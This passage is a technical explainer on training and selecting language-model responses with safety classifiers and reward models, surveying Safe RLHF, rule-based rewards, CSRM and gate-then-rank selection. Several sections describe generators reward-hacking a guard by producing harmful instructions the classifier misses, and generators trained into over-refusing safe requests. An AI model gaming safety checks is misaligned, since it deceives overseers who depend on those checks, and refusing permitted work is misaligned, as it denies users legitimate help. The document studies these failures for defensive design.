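The Qwen Team dealt with part of this problem before training. It drew eight responses to each prompt from the original generator and dropped the prompt if all were safe or all were unsafe. This left about 6,700 prompts for direct answers and 13,700 for answers with thinking. The remaining prompts are informative for the original generator, but once almost every response passes during training, most groups have identical labels again.

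The mixed groups that remain are not very informative either. If one response in eight fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven each get 0.38, whether they are excellent answers or curt refusals. As unsafe responses become rarer, a failure is also more likely to be the guard's mistake. Suppose the guard flags 90 percent of unsafe responses and 1 percent of safe ones. Once only 2 responses in 1,000 are unsafe, about 85 percent of the responses it flags are safe. The generator then learns mainly to avoid safe responses that look risky, which is another cause of over-refusal.

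### Rewarding the guard's probability

The probability behind a guard's label can separate responses that the label treats as equal. A developer can use the guard's rescaled probability of "safe" as the reward:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{safe}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

Two responses that score 0.97 and 0.80 would both pass a threshold of 0.5, but this reward distinguishes them.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by GRPO with a continuous safety reward between 0 and 1, derived from a guard model. They added a reward of 0 or 1 for correct format. Their main safety measure averages the rates of harmful responses on three tests with the rate of refusals on harmless prompts, so lower is better. GRPO reduced it from 48.2 to 37.0 percent, and average accuracy on reasoning tests rose from 45.0 to 45.7 percent.

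GRPO was the baseline for ThinkSafe, the researchers' own method, which uses the guard as a filter instead of a reward. The original generator is instructed to refuse harmful prompts and answers benign prompts as usual. It is then fine-tuned on the responses left after the guard discards the unsafe ones. ThinkSafe reached 29.7 percent on the safety measure and took about 3 hours, compared with 21 for GRPO, but reasoning accuracy fell to 44.0 percent.

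A filter can also select data that teach the generator little. In one variant, Lee and colleagues left out the instruction to refuse and kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe, which selected mostly prompts that the generator already handled well. With this variant, the safety measure for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 19.6 to 21.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for ThinkSafe.

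The comparison with GRPO covers only one small model. Llama Guard 3 both selected ThinkSafe's training data and rated how harmful the trained model's responses were, so the test can't distinguish a model that became safer from one that learned to write what Llama Guard 3 accepts.

A continuous reward doesn't remove the problem of nearly identical groups, because GRPO turns even the gap between 0.9990 and 0.9998 into full-sized advantages.

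### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's researchers avoided a reward for safety alone by asking more specific questions about each response. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, start from a policy that says which kind of response each kind of request should get. There are three:

- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. It suits requests such as instructions for a violent crime.
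- A soft refusal acknowledges the user's distress but declines to give what they asked for. It suits requests for methods of self-harm.
- Compliance is a full answer. It suits ordinary requests and those that only mention a sensitive subject, such as a request to classify a hateful message.

The researchers then break each ideal into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental towards the user" and "complies with at least part of the request". A language model, the grader, evaluates the response against each proposition, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature, $\phi_i$. Other features combine several propositions into classes such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the desired response type. The researchers found that language models were more accurate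 on narrow questions like these than when applying a whole policy at once.

The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

As an invented example, the weights for a request that deserves a hard refusal could be −4 for complying, −1.5 for being judgmental and 0.5 for an apology.

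| Response | Helpfulness score | Complies | Judgmental | Apology | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the instructions | 2.5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Refuses with a lecture | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank these responses in exactly the wrong order. The weights correct the order, but the lecture scores only 0.41 higher than the instructions.

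#### Fitting the weights

Developers don't have to guess the weights. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the policy determines which is better, and the fitting procedure minimises the average of

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big).$$

This loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 higher than the other. In the example, the polite refusal scores 1.67 higher than the lecture, so that pair has no loss. The lecture and the instructions have a loss of 0.59. Changing the weight on compliance from −4 to −5 would widen the gap between their scores to 1.35 and remove the loss.

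The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic data, for which a model wrote four responses of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. Fitting took a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the wording of the grader's questions. Accuracy on those labels rose from 44 percent for the smallest grader to 94 percent for the largest, and generators trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests.

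#### What the rules achieved

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a large generator. All three learned from helpfulness data. One also learned from human safety ratings, and another also learned from the rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team rated the responses without knowing which version had written them.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Harmonic mean |
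|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

Training with the rules gave the best balance, although training with human ratings gave a safer generator. The rules' lead over helpfulness training in the last column is small compared with the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The safety gain was clearer on 790 real user prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. Llama Guard 2 classified 85.7 percent of the responses as safe after helpfulness training, 95.2 percent after training with the rules and 98.8 percent after training with human ratings.

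Reward models trained on human ratings can also lead to over-refusal. The first generator trained with human safety ratings refused every safe request in the test. In its reward model's safety data, refusals appeared as good responses three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. These data made up only 1 percent of all comparisons. The researchers added more examples of bad refusals before running the comparison in the table.

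They also trained a generator on the rules alone for safety-related prompts, without the helpfulness score, and over-refusal increased only slightly. The guard-only experiment with Qwen3-4B had a very different outcome, probably because the rules penalize refusing a request that deserves an answer. A reward based only on labels can work if the labels cover unwanted refusals as well as harm.

The rules depend on which type of response each prompt should get, so another classifier is needed to label the prompts. Human labels agreed with the automatic ones for 96 percent of the prompts marked for soft refusal, 90 percent of those marked for hard refusal and 85 percent of those marked for compliance. If a prompt is mislabelled, training rewards the wrong behaviour even when the grader assesses the response accurately.

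According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI also warns that rules are harder to define for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where training still has to rely mainly on the ordinary reward model.

### The case for a calibrated safety score

Jiang and colleagues consider classifier probabilities too peaked to guide training. They also object to judges that reason at length, because these judges' probabilities can be too flat or confidently wrong. Their alternative, the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), gives graded scores under whatever written safety policy the developer supplies.

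CSRM's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe":

$$r = \ln\frac{p_{\text{safe}}}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

Any guard model that outputs these words could produce the same kind of number, but CSRM is trained differently. Besides ordinary labels, it learns from pairs in which the response stays the same and the policy changes. For example, if a strict policy bans all blood and a lenient one bans only severed limbs, a scene with a nosebleed should score higher under the lenient policy. Such comparisons teach the model how serious a violation is without anyone grading the responses for severity.

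A language model wrote the stricter and more lenient rules and sometimes got them wrong, so the researchers kept a pair only if they were confident that the strict rule banned at least 95 percent of the responses the lenient rule banned. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 percent had the intended order.

#### Calibration and severity

The researchers measured calibration with a version of expected calibration error that smooths over confidence levels instead of sorting verdicts into bins. Lower values indicate better calibration.

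| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.051 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.092 | 0.156 | 0.042 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.076 |
| CSRM (8B) | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.047 |

CoSApien is the fairest test because its policies are unfamiliar to CSRM, which was trained on other examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix. CSRM's error on CoSApien is about half that of the next best model, though the test has only 200 prompts. On WildGuardMix, ShieldGemma is slightly better calibrated than CSRM.

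The researchers tested severity with new pairs of strict and lenient rules. CSRM gave the higher score to the correct member of the pair 78.2 percent of the time on the BeaverTails version and 64.8 percent on the WildGuardMix version. The best of three other models reached 65.1 and 59.8 percent. Without training on stricter and more lenient rules, CSRM's accuracy on BeaverTails fell to 58.3 percent. The test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, and the researchers don't claim the result extends to other kinds of severity judgement.

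#### Training with the score

Jiang and colleagues used CSRM to train Mistral-7B, an older model with little safety training, to follow a different safety policy in each of five domains. The reward was CSRM's safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. They used REINFORCE++, which resembles GRPO but normalises advantages across the whole batch of responses. In comparison runs, they replaced CSRM's score with one from either Llama Guard 3 or Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model asked to judge safety. Each cell gives the trained Mistral model's safety, then its helpfulness.

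| Domain | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab book publisher | 0.622, 4.46 | 0.916, 3.80 | 0.766, 4.75 |
| Film production | 0.778, 4.28 | 0.866, 3.49 | 0.810, 4.93 |
| Game development | 0.709, 4.48 | 0.869, 3.59 | 0.797, 4.72 |
| Language learning | 0.709, 4.48 | 0.931, 3.04 | 0.825, 4.71 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.838, 4.53 | 0.941, 4.12 | 0.850, 4.89 |

CSRM led to safer and more helpful generators than Llama Guard 3 in all five domains, and these generators also had the highest combined scores. But their safety scores were 0.056 to 0.150 lower than the Llama 3.1 baseline's in every domain. Their combined scores were still higher because they were more helpful. Jiang and colleagues consider the baseline overly cautious, which may be true, but an operator who needs a minimum level of safety might still prefer it.

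The training method also affected the balance between safety and helpfulness. With an offline method that learns from a fixed set of response pairs, CSRM's safety was 0.975 for game development and 0.990 for language learning. With REINFORCE++, safety fell to 0.797 and 0.825, while helpfulness rose by 1.04 and 0.72. The generator may have traded safety for helpfulness, or it may have begun to exploit errors in the safety score.

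The researchers say they did not specifically study reward hacking. They also note that a configurable reward can accept responses that give users what they want without literally breaking the rules.

These results don't show whether peaked probabilities are the problem. Llama Guard 3 hardly responds to custom policies, so its reward may have failed because it enforced the wrong rules. Its figures for game development and language learning are identical, which could be a copying error. A fairer test would be to train a guard on the same policies without the severity pairs, correct its probabilities by temperature scaling, and compare the two models as rewards.

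### Training a generator to avoid uncertain cases

Even a graded reward for safety may suit a system badly if a guard also screens the final responses. *Don't Walk the Line* argues that training a generator to pass the filter can produce responses just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. The proposed remedy, Boundary Guidance, rewards responses about which the guard is confident:

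$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|.$$

Here $u$ is the score of a helpfulness reward model and $t$ is the guard's probability that the response is unsafe.

In a simple case, a correct decision by the filter is worth 1, a wrong one is worth $-1$, and $t$ is well calibrated. Showing the response is then worth $(1-t) - t = 1-2t$ on average, and blocking it is worth $2t-1$. The better choice is therefore worth $2\,|t-0.5|$, which is zero at the threshold and rises on both sides of it. The paper proves a more general version, in which the value of showing a response falls as $t$ rises and the value of blocking it does not fall.

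The reward gives a response with $t = 0.98$ the same bonus as one with $t = 0.02$, because the filter will almost certainly block the first. This makes sense only while the filter is running, since without it users would see the clearly harmful responses that training had encouraged.

The experiment used four generators, with Llama Guard 2 as the guard. GPT-4.1 rated the output of the whole system, including the filter. Each cell gives helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4, then harmfulness.

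| Generator | Original | Both rewards | Guard term alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13, 0.27 | 2.26, 0.17 | 1.40, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72, 0.19 | 2.75, 0.04 | 2.75, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63, 0.07 | 2.66, 0.04 | 2.67, 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77, 0.14 | 2.71, 0.03 | 2.80, 0.05 |

With the guard term alone, the smallest generator came to refuse almost everything, but the three larger ones became less harmful without losing helpfulness overall. This is the best evidence here that guards do not always fail as the only reward. The choice of prompts may be one reason. Of the 7,880 training prompts, 3,000 were ordinary instructions, for which a normal answer already earns nearly the full bonus and refusing gains nothing, whereas the Qwen Team trained only on harmful prompts. *Don't Walk the Line* suggests instead that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward.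 Each setting had only one training run, with responses of at most 96 tokens, and longer training might have pushed the larger models towards refusal too.

The quality of the guard also affected the results. When ShieldGemma-2B replaced Llama Guard 2 as the only reward for the 7-billion-parameter generator, harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but so did helpfulness, from 2.99 to 2.10.

Another variant rewarded responses to harmful prompts for being more obviously unsafe, so that the filter would catch them. Harmfulness rose for three of the four generators, from 0.19 to 0.29 for the 7-billion-parameter one, and all four became less helpful. The generators learned to write more explicit harmful responses, and the filter still missed some of them.

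### Classifiers are proxies too

Training can exploit a guard's errors just as it exploits a reward model's. Adding a helpfulness score can make this more tempting. Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt earn these hybrid rewards, with invented helpfulness scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions that the guard catches | 4 | −10 | −1.39 |
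| Refusal | 1 | −5 | −0.49 |
| Safe alternative | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Harmful instructions that the guard misses | 4 | 4 | 1.12 |

The missed instructions get the largest advantage, so the update reinforces them most. Under the guard-only reward, they would get the same reward as a refusal or a safe alternative. The penalty for refusing prevents excessive refusal, but it also increases the incentive to produce instructions that the guard misses.

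The two judges' ratings of Qwen3-4B are consistent with over-optimisation. Hybrid training cut the share of responses that WildGuard rated unsafe from 35.3 to 1.9 percent, a 95 percent reduction, and the share that Qwen3-235B rated unsafe from 52.5 to 13.5 percent, a 74 percent reduction. The generator may have learned what guard models accept better than it learned to be safe. But the gap between the two reductions doesn't prove this, because Qwen3-235B was already the stricter judge before training, and a generator that rarely refuses produces more content that a strict judge could rate unsafe.

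Boundary Guidance carries a similar risk because it rewards the guard's confidence whether or not the guard's classification is correct. If a guard assigns a 98 percent probability that a harmful response is safe, the response earns almost the full bonus. *Don't Walk the Line* acknowledges that training could make such responses more common.

None of these experiments shows whether true safety peaked and then fell during training. The Qwen Team plotted safety and refusals during training, but they used Qwen3Guard for both measurements and for the reward, so a decline in true safety might not have appeared in the plots.

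## Combining a category gate with a quality score

In best-of-N selection, a classifier can apply one threshold to every prompt, and a reward model can rank the responses that pass. Gate-then-rank selection uses both:

1. The generator writes $N$ responses.
2. The classifier estimates the probability that each response violates each category. The system rejects any response that reaches the threshold for at least one category.
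3. The reward model scores the remaining responses for quality, and the system returns the one with the highest score.
4. If no response remains, the system generates another batch, refuses, or passes the conversation to a person.

In this invented example, a user asks how to get a deposit back from a former landlord. The operator rejects a response if its probability reaches 0.05 for violence, or 0.20 for either personal information or illegal acts. The last column adds the quality score to a safety score, which is 10 × (1 − the highest of the three probabilities).

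| Response | Quality | Violence | Personal information | Illegal acts | Gate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: steps for a court claim, with a letter template | 7.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | pass | 17.2 |
| 2: the same steps, no template | 6.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | pass | 16.0 |
| 3: letter threatening to report invented tax fraud | 9.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | reject | 17.3 |
| 4: go round with friends and frighten him | 8.3 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.06 | reject | 17.4 |
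| 5: correct steps, plus his home address to post online | 7.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.05 | reject | 11.4 |
| 6: refusal to discuss legal matters | 1.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | pass | 11.3 |
| 7: sympathy, no advice | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | pass | 12.1 |
| 8: break in and take goods of equal value | 5.9 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.88 | reject | 7.1 |

Responses 1, 2, 6 and 7 pass the gate, and the reward model picks response 1 from among them. Ranking by the sum picks response 4 instead, because its quality score is 0.9 higher and its safety score only 0.7 lower. The sum also gives a 9 percent chance of violence the same weight as a 9 percent chance of any other violation, although the operator set a stricter limit for violence.

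A gate has a different weakness, because it does not penalize a response whose probability is just below the threshold. If the threshold for violence were 0.10, response 4 would pass and then be selected because it has the highest quality score.

The operator should set a limit in advance on how many batches the fallback in step 4 can draw. When all 16 candidates are unsafe, the classifier with 95 percent recall from the earlier example lets at least one through 56 percent of the time. A second batch of unsafe responses raises that to 81 percent. If the generator never writes a safe response, a system that keeps trying until something passes will eventually return an unsafe one.

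### Selection pressure from the gate and from the ranking

Suppose the gate passes 80 percent of the generator's responses to a prompt. Each of those responses becomes $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original generator is

$$\ln\frac{1}{0.8} = -\ln 0.8 = 0.22 \text{ nats}.$$

This doesn't depend on $N$, because each response passes or fails by itself. Unsafe responses that the gate misses also become 1.25 times as likely for any $N$.

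Ranking adds pressure that grows with $N$. Picking the best of $n$ passing responses adds at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats. With $N = 16$, about 13 responses pass and ranking adds at most 1.64 nats. With $N = 64$, about 51 pass and it adds at most 2.95 nats. The divergences from gating and ranking can be summed because the winner always comes from the responses that passed. For $N = 64$ the total is 3.17 nats, the same as for best-of-64 without a gate, because the gate leaves fewer responses to rank.

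The divergence caused by the gate varies between prompts. If only 5 percent of the responses to a harmful request pass, the gate alone contributes 3.0 nats. Even this large change leaves the relative probabilities of the passing responses the same. The ranking changes them, and it can make an unsafe response that the gate missed far more likely if the reward model gives it a high score.

### How often the winner is unsafe

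A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 10 percent of responses are unsafe. The gate misses 5 percent of the unsafe responses and passes 98 percent of the safe ones, and its errors are independent. Of all responses, 0.5 percent are then unsafe and pass, while 88.2 percent are safe and pass. A random response that passed is unsafe with probability

$$\frac{0.005}{0.005+0.882} = 0.0056.$$

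If the quality score is unrelated to safety, the winner is also unsafe 0.56 percent of the time. But if the score always ranks unsafe compliance above a safe reply, the winner is unsafe whenever at least one of the $N$ responses is unsafe and passes the gate, which has probability $1-0.995^N$.

| N | Gate, score unrelated to safety | Gate, score prefers unsafe compliance | No gate, score prefers unsafe compliance |
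|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56% | 2.0% | 34% |
| 16 | 0.56% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 64 | 0.56% | 27% | 99.9% |

The last two columns show a worst case, but a conceivable one, since *Let Them Down Easy!* found two reward models that ranked full compliance with harmful requests first. Under these assumptions, the largest $N$ that keeps unsafe winners below 1 percent is 2. To allow $N = 64$, the gate would have to catch 99.84 percent of unsafe responses instead of 95 percent. A cap on $N$ chosen for quality alone could be much too high for safety.

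The assumption of independent errors also matters. Suppose instead that the gate misses every unsafe response on 5 percent of prompts and none on the rest. Its recall is still 95 percent, but the overall share of unsafe winners cannot exceed 5 percent. At $N = 16$, that share is 4.1 percent overall but 81 percent on the prompts where the gate fails. A user who found such a prompt could exploit it repeatedly.

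The robot experiment by Khattar and colleagues separates two ways of selecting an unsafe movement. In an accepted unsafe choice, the simulator predicts the violation, but a high task score outweighs it. In a missed unsafe choice, the simulator predicts no violation. A gate prevents accepted unsafe choices but not missed ones. When the researchers tested gate-then-rank selection, missed unsafe choices rose with $N$, but part of that rise may come from counting more decisions. At $N = 5$, they left out 268 decisions in which the gate rejected every candidate, while at $N = 75$ there were no such decisions.

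Their other counts don't have this problem. When the system ranked movements by the sum of the two scores, the number of decisions hardly changed with $N$, but missed unsafe choices still rose from 17 to 50 with the simulator in which the arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 with the one in which it responded too strongly. A gate would have made the same choices, because all movements predicted to be safe had the same safety score, so the sum picked the one with the highest task score.

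#### Testing the winners

Testing a gate on random responses can therefore badly underestimate the risk. In the worst case above with $N = 16$, about 6 of 1,000 random responses that passed the gate would be unsafe, compared with 77 of 1,000 winners. Developers should run the whole system at its intended $N$ on held-out prompts, including harmful ones, and have people or an independent judge label the responses that users would have seen. If none of 3,000 winners is unsafe, the true rate on such prompts is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Developers should repeat the test whenever they change the generator or reward model or increase $N$, because each of these changes which responses win.

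If too many winners are unsafe, the operator can lower $N$, tighten the thresholds or add a second classifier. To save computation, the second classifier can check the remaining responses in order of quality score and stop at the first one that passes. If it also misses 5 percent of unsafe responses and its errors are independent of the first one's, the worst case at $N = 16$ falls from 7.7 percent to about 0.4 percent. Two classifiers trained on the same labels would probably share many errors and give less protection.

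### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

Training needs a different design, because a response that fails the gate still needs a reward. *Llama 2* describes an early solution from 2023, which used Meta's separate reward models for safety, $R_s$, and helpfulness, $R_h$. Both scores ran from 0 to 1, and a rule chose between them:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

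Meta tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses and used only the safety score as the reward for them. For all other prompts, the reward was the helpfulness score unless the response fell below the safety threshold. The training program then converted the chosen score back to an unbounded scale, standardised it and subtracted a KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 but a recall of only 0.55, so it missed 45 percent of unsafe responses. On an untagged prompt, those responses would have received their full helpfulness score. A fixed threshold is also questionable in principle for a model trained on pairs of responses. However, Meta found its reward models' scores well calibrated overall when it compared them with three annotators' ratings of single responses.

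The rule creates a sudden jump in reward. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.90 earns 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.90 if its safety score is 0.16. On a tagged prompt, a curt refusal with a safety score of 0.98 beats a careful, useful reply with 0.93, as can also happen with a guard-only reward. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, a commentary, also criticises how the method handles responses that score high on one model and low on the other. Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward is a later rule of this kind, but it limits the rewards for unsafe responses and refusals instead of switching to a safety score.

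### Safe RLHF's cost model and constraint

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the switch with a limit on average harm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Annotators first labelled each response as safe or harmful by checking it against 14 categories, then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 percent when a single ranking covered both.

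The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together trained a cost model, whose score $c$ rises with harm. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_1)-c(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

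If two harmful responses have costs of 2.0 and 0.5, the first term, which compares the pair, is 0.20, and the two label terms add up to 0.60. Subtracting 1 from both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the sum of the other two to 1.29, because the second response's cost is now on the safe side of zero. The labels thus fix the zero point, which training on pairs alone leaves undetermined, while the model learns from the pairs which of two harmful responses is worse. In the first round of training, the cost model ordered 74.5 percent of test pairs correctly and put 95.6 percent of responses on the correct side of zero. In the two later rounds, it put about 85 percent of responses on the correct side.

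#### How the multiplier works

The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't guarantee that. They therefore limited the average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau.$$

The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Training maximises $(r - \lambda c)/(1+\lambda)$, along with a KL penalty. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets the weight on cost, and the program adjusts it according to a running average of the cost, $\bar c$:

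$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar c - \tau).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and the limit $\tau$ is −3. An average cost of −1 is 2 above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by $0.04 \times 2$ to 1.08. If the average cost were −5, $\lambda$ would fall to 0.92 and helpfulness would count for more. Developers therefore choose an acceptable average cost instead of guessing a weight.

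An average cost can meet the limit even when some responses are harmful. If nine responses each have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −4, which meets the limit of −3 although the tenth response is harmful. Very safe responses can make up for a harmful one, much as helpfulness can in a summed score.

#### Results

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. Human annotators judged 53.1 percent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5 percent after the third round. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful. The constraint wasn't the only cause of these gains, because the researchers also collected new comparisons in each round and added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions.

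The researchers also compared Safe RLHF's adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still gave less improvement than Safe RLHF, according to GPT-4. The researchers also tried using a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost. This improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did, which supports training on ordered pairs as well as labels, at least in this setting.

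### What came after Safe RLHF

Several later methods address the weaknesses of a limit on average cost. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained generator will meet its limit. The paper's method is designed to meet the limit with high probability. Rare, severe failures could still occur if the limit applied only to average cost, so other methods constrain the whole distribution of costs.

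*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF also takes a lot of memory, because it has to train a reward model, a cost model and the generator. The paper's method builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier.

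Researchers still use the original design. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its algorithm on Safe RLHF's objective, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released, and caps the multiplier. The trained generator had only 70 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about large chatbots.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the constraint to best-of-N selection, which avoids training the generator. Their system returns the response with the highest $r - \lambda c$. To choose $\lambda$, they sample several responses to each of a small set of prompts and estimate the average cost for different values of $\lambda$. The average cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search can quickly find the smallest value that meets the limit.

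This is still a weighted sum. At $\lambda = 0.6$, the value for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, an extra 0.6 points of helpfulness offsets one point of cost. The method therefore controls average cost but can return a response that a gate would reject.

With the released Safe RLHF models as judges, this version of best-of-N balanced helpfulness and safety on 1,024 test prompts better than the other methods that leave the generator unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, changing $\lambda$ made little difference, even when it was set to zero. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini does not fully separate the two qualities in its ratings, since its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF judges. This is plausible, but the Safe RLHF judges were trained on data labelled in much the same way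 as the selection models' data, so they may share those models' errors.

#### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI took a different route for GPT-5 in 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a reward of

$$r = h \times s,$$

where helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ both lie between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets $s = 0$ and therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but earns little, because $h$ is low. A refusal that explains itself and offers a useful alternative can score well, since $h$ also counts help with the user's underlying goals.

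Even when the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can offset moderate harm. In the earlier example about losing ten kilograms, the near-starvation plan would score 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the slower plan 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the near-starvation plan would still win narrowly. It would lose clearly only if the safety model scored it near zero, as a serious violation.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, judged responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of responses safe after the new training, compared with 87 percent after training to refuse. They found the newly trained model's response more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent. But an automated grader found slightly more unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illicit behaviour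 after the new training. OpenAI also changed the fine-tuning examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from multiplying the two scores.

### Training and gating with the same classifier

Using the same classifier to train the generator and to gate its responses can make the whole system less safe, even if the generator writes fewer unsafe responses. Suppose that before training, 10 percent of responses are unsafe and the classifier misses 5 percent of those, so unsafe responses that pass the gate make up 0.5 percent of all responses. Training cuts the unsafe share to 2 percent, but mostly by removing responses the classifier would have caught, and the classifier now misses half of the unsafe responses that remain. Those that pass then make up 1 percent of all responses. If the quality score always ranks them highest, the share of selected responses that are unsafe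 at $N = 16$ rises from 7.7 to 14.9 percent.

Using a different classifier as the gate reduces this risk, as long as the two don't make the same errors. A third judge, used for neither training nor selection, can test the result. The table lists a tool for each task and what to check before using it.

| Task | Tool | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking acceptable answers to one prompt | Reward model | Picks good winners on the operator's own kind of prompt; true reward still holds up at the intended N |
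| Blocking named harms | Category classifier with a threshold for each category | Recall in every category; false alarms on harmless lookalikes; labels that follow the operator's safety policy |
| Choosing among candidates that may be unsafe | Category gate, then reward model | Share of unsafe winners at the intended N; a limit on retries; a working fallback when nothing passes |
| Training for helpfulness and safety | Helpfulness reward combined with a graded safety score or cost, plus a way to discourage needless refusals | Refusals on harmless prompts; worst responses as well as average cost; safety according to a judge not used in training |
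| Auditing a generator or a whole system | Category labels to locate failures, severity scores to grade them, and human review of a sample | Independence from the training reward and the gate; enough examples in each category; agreement with human labels |
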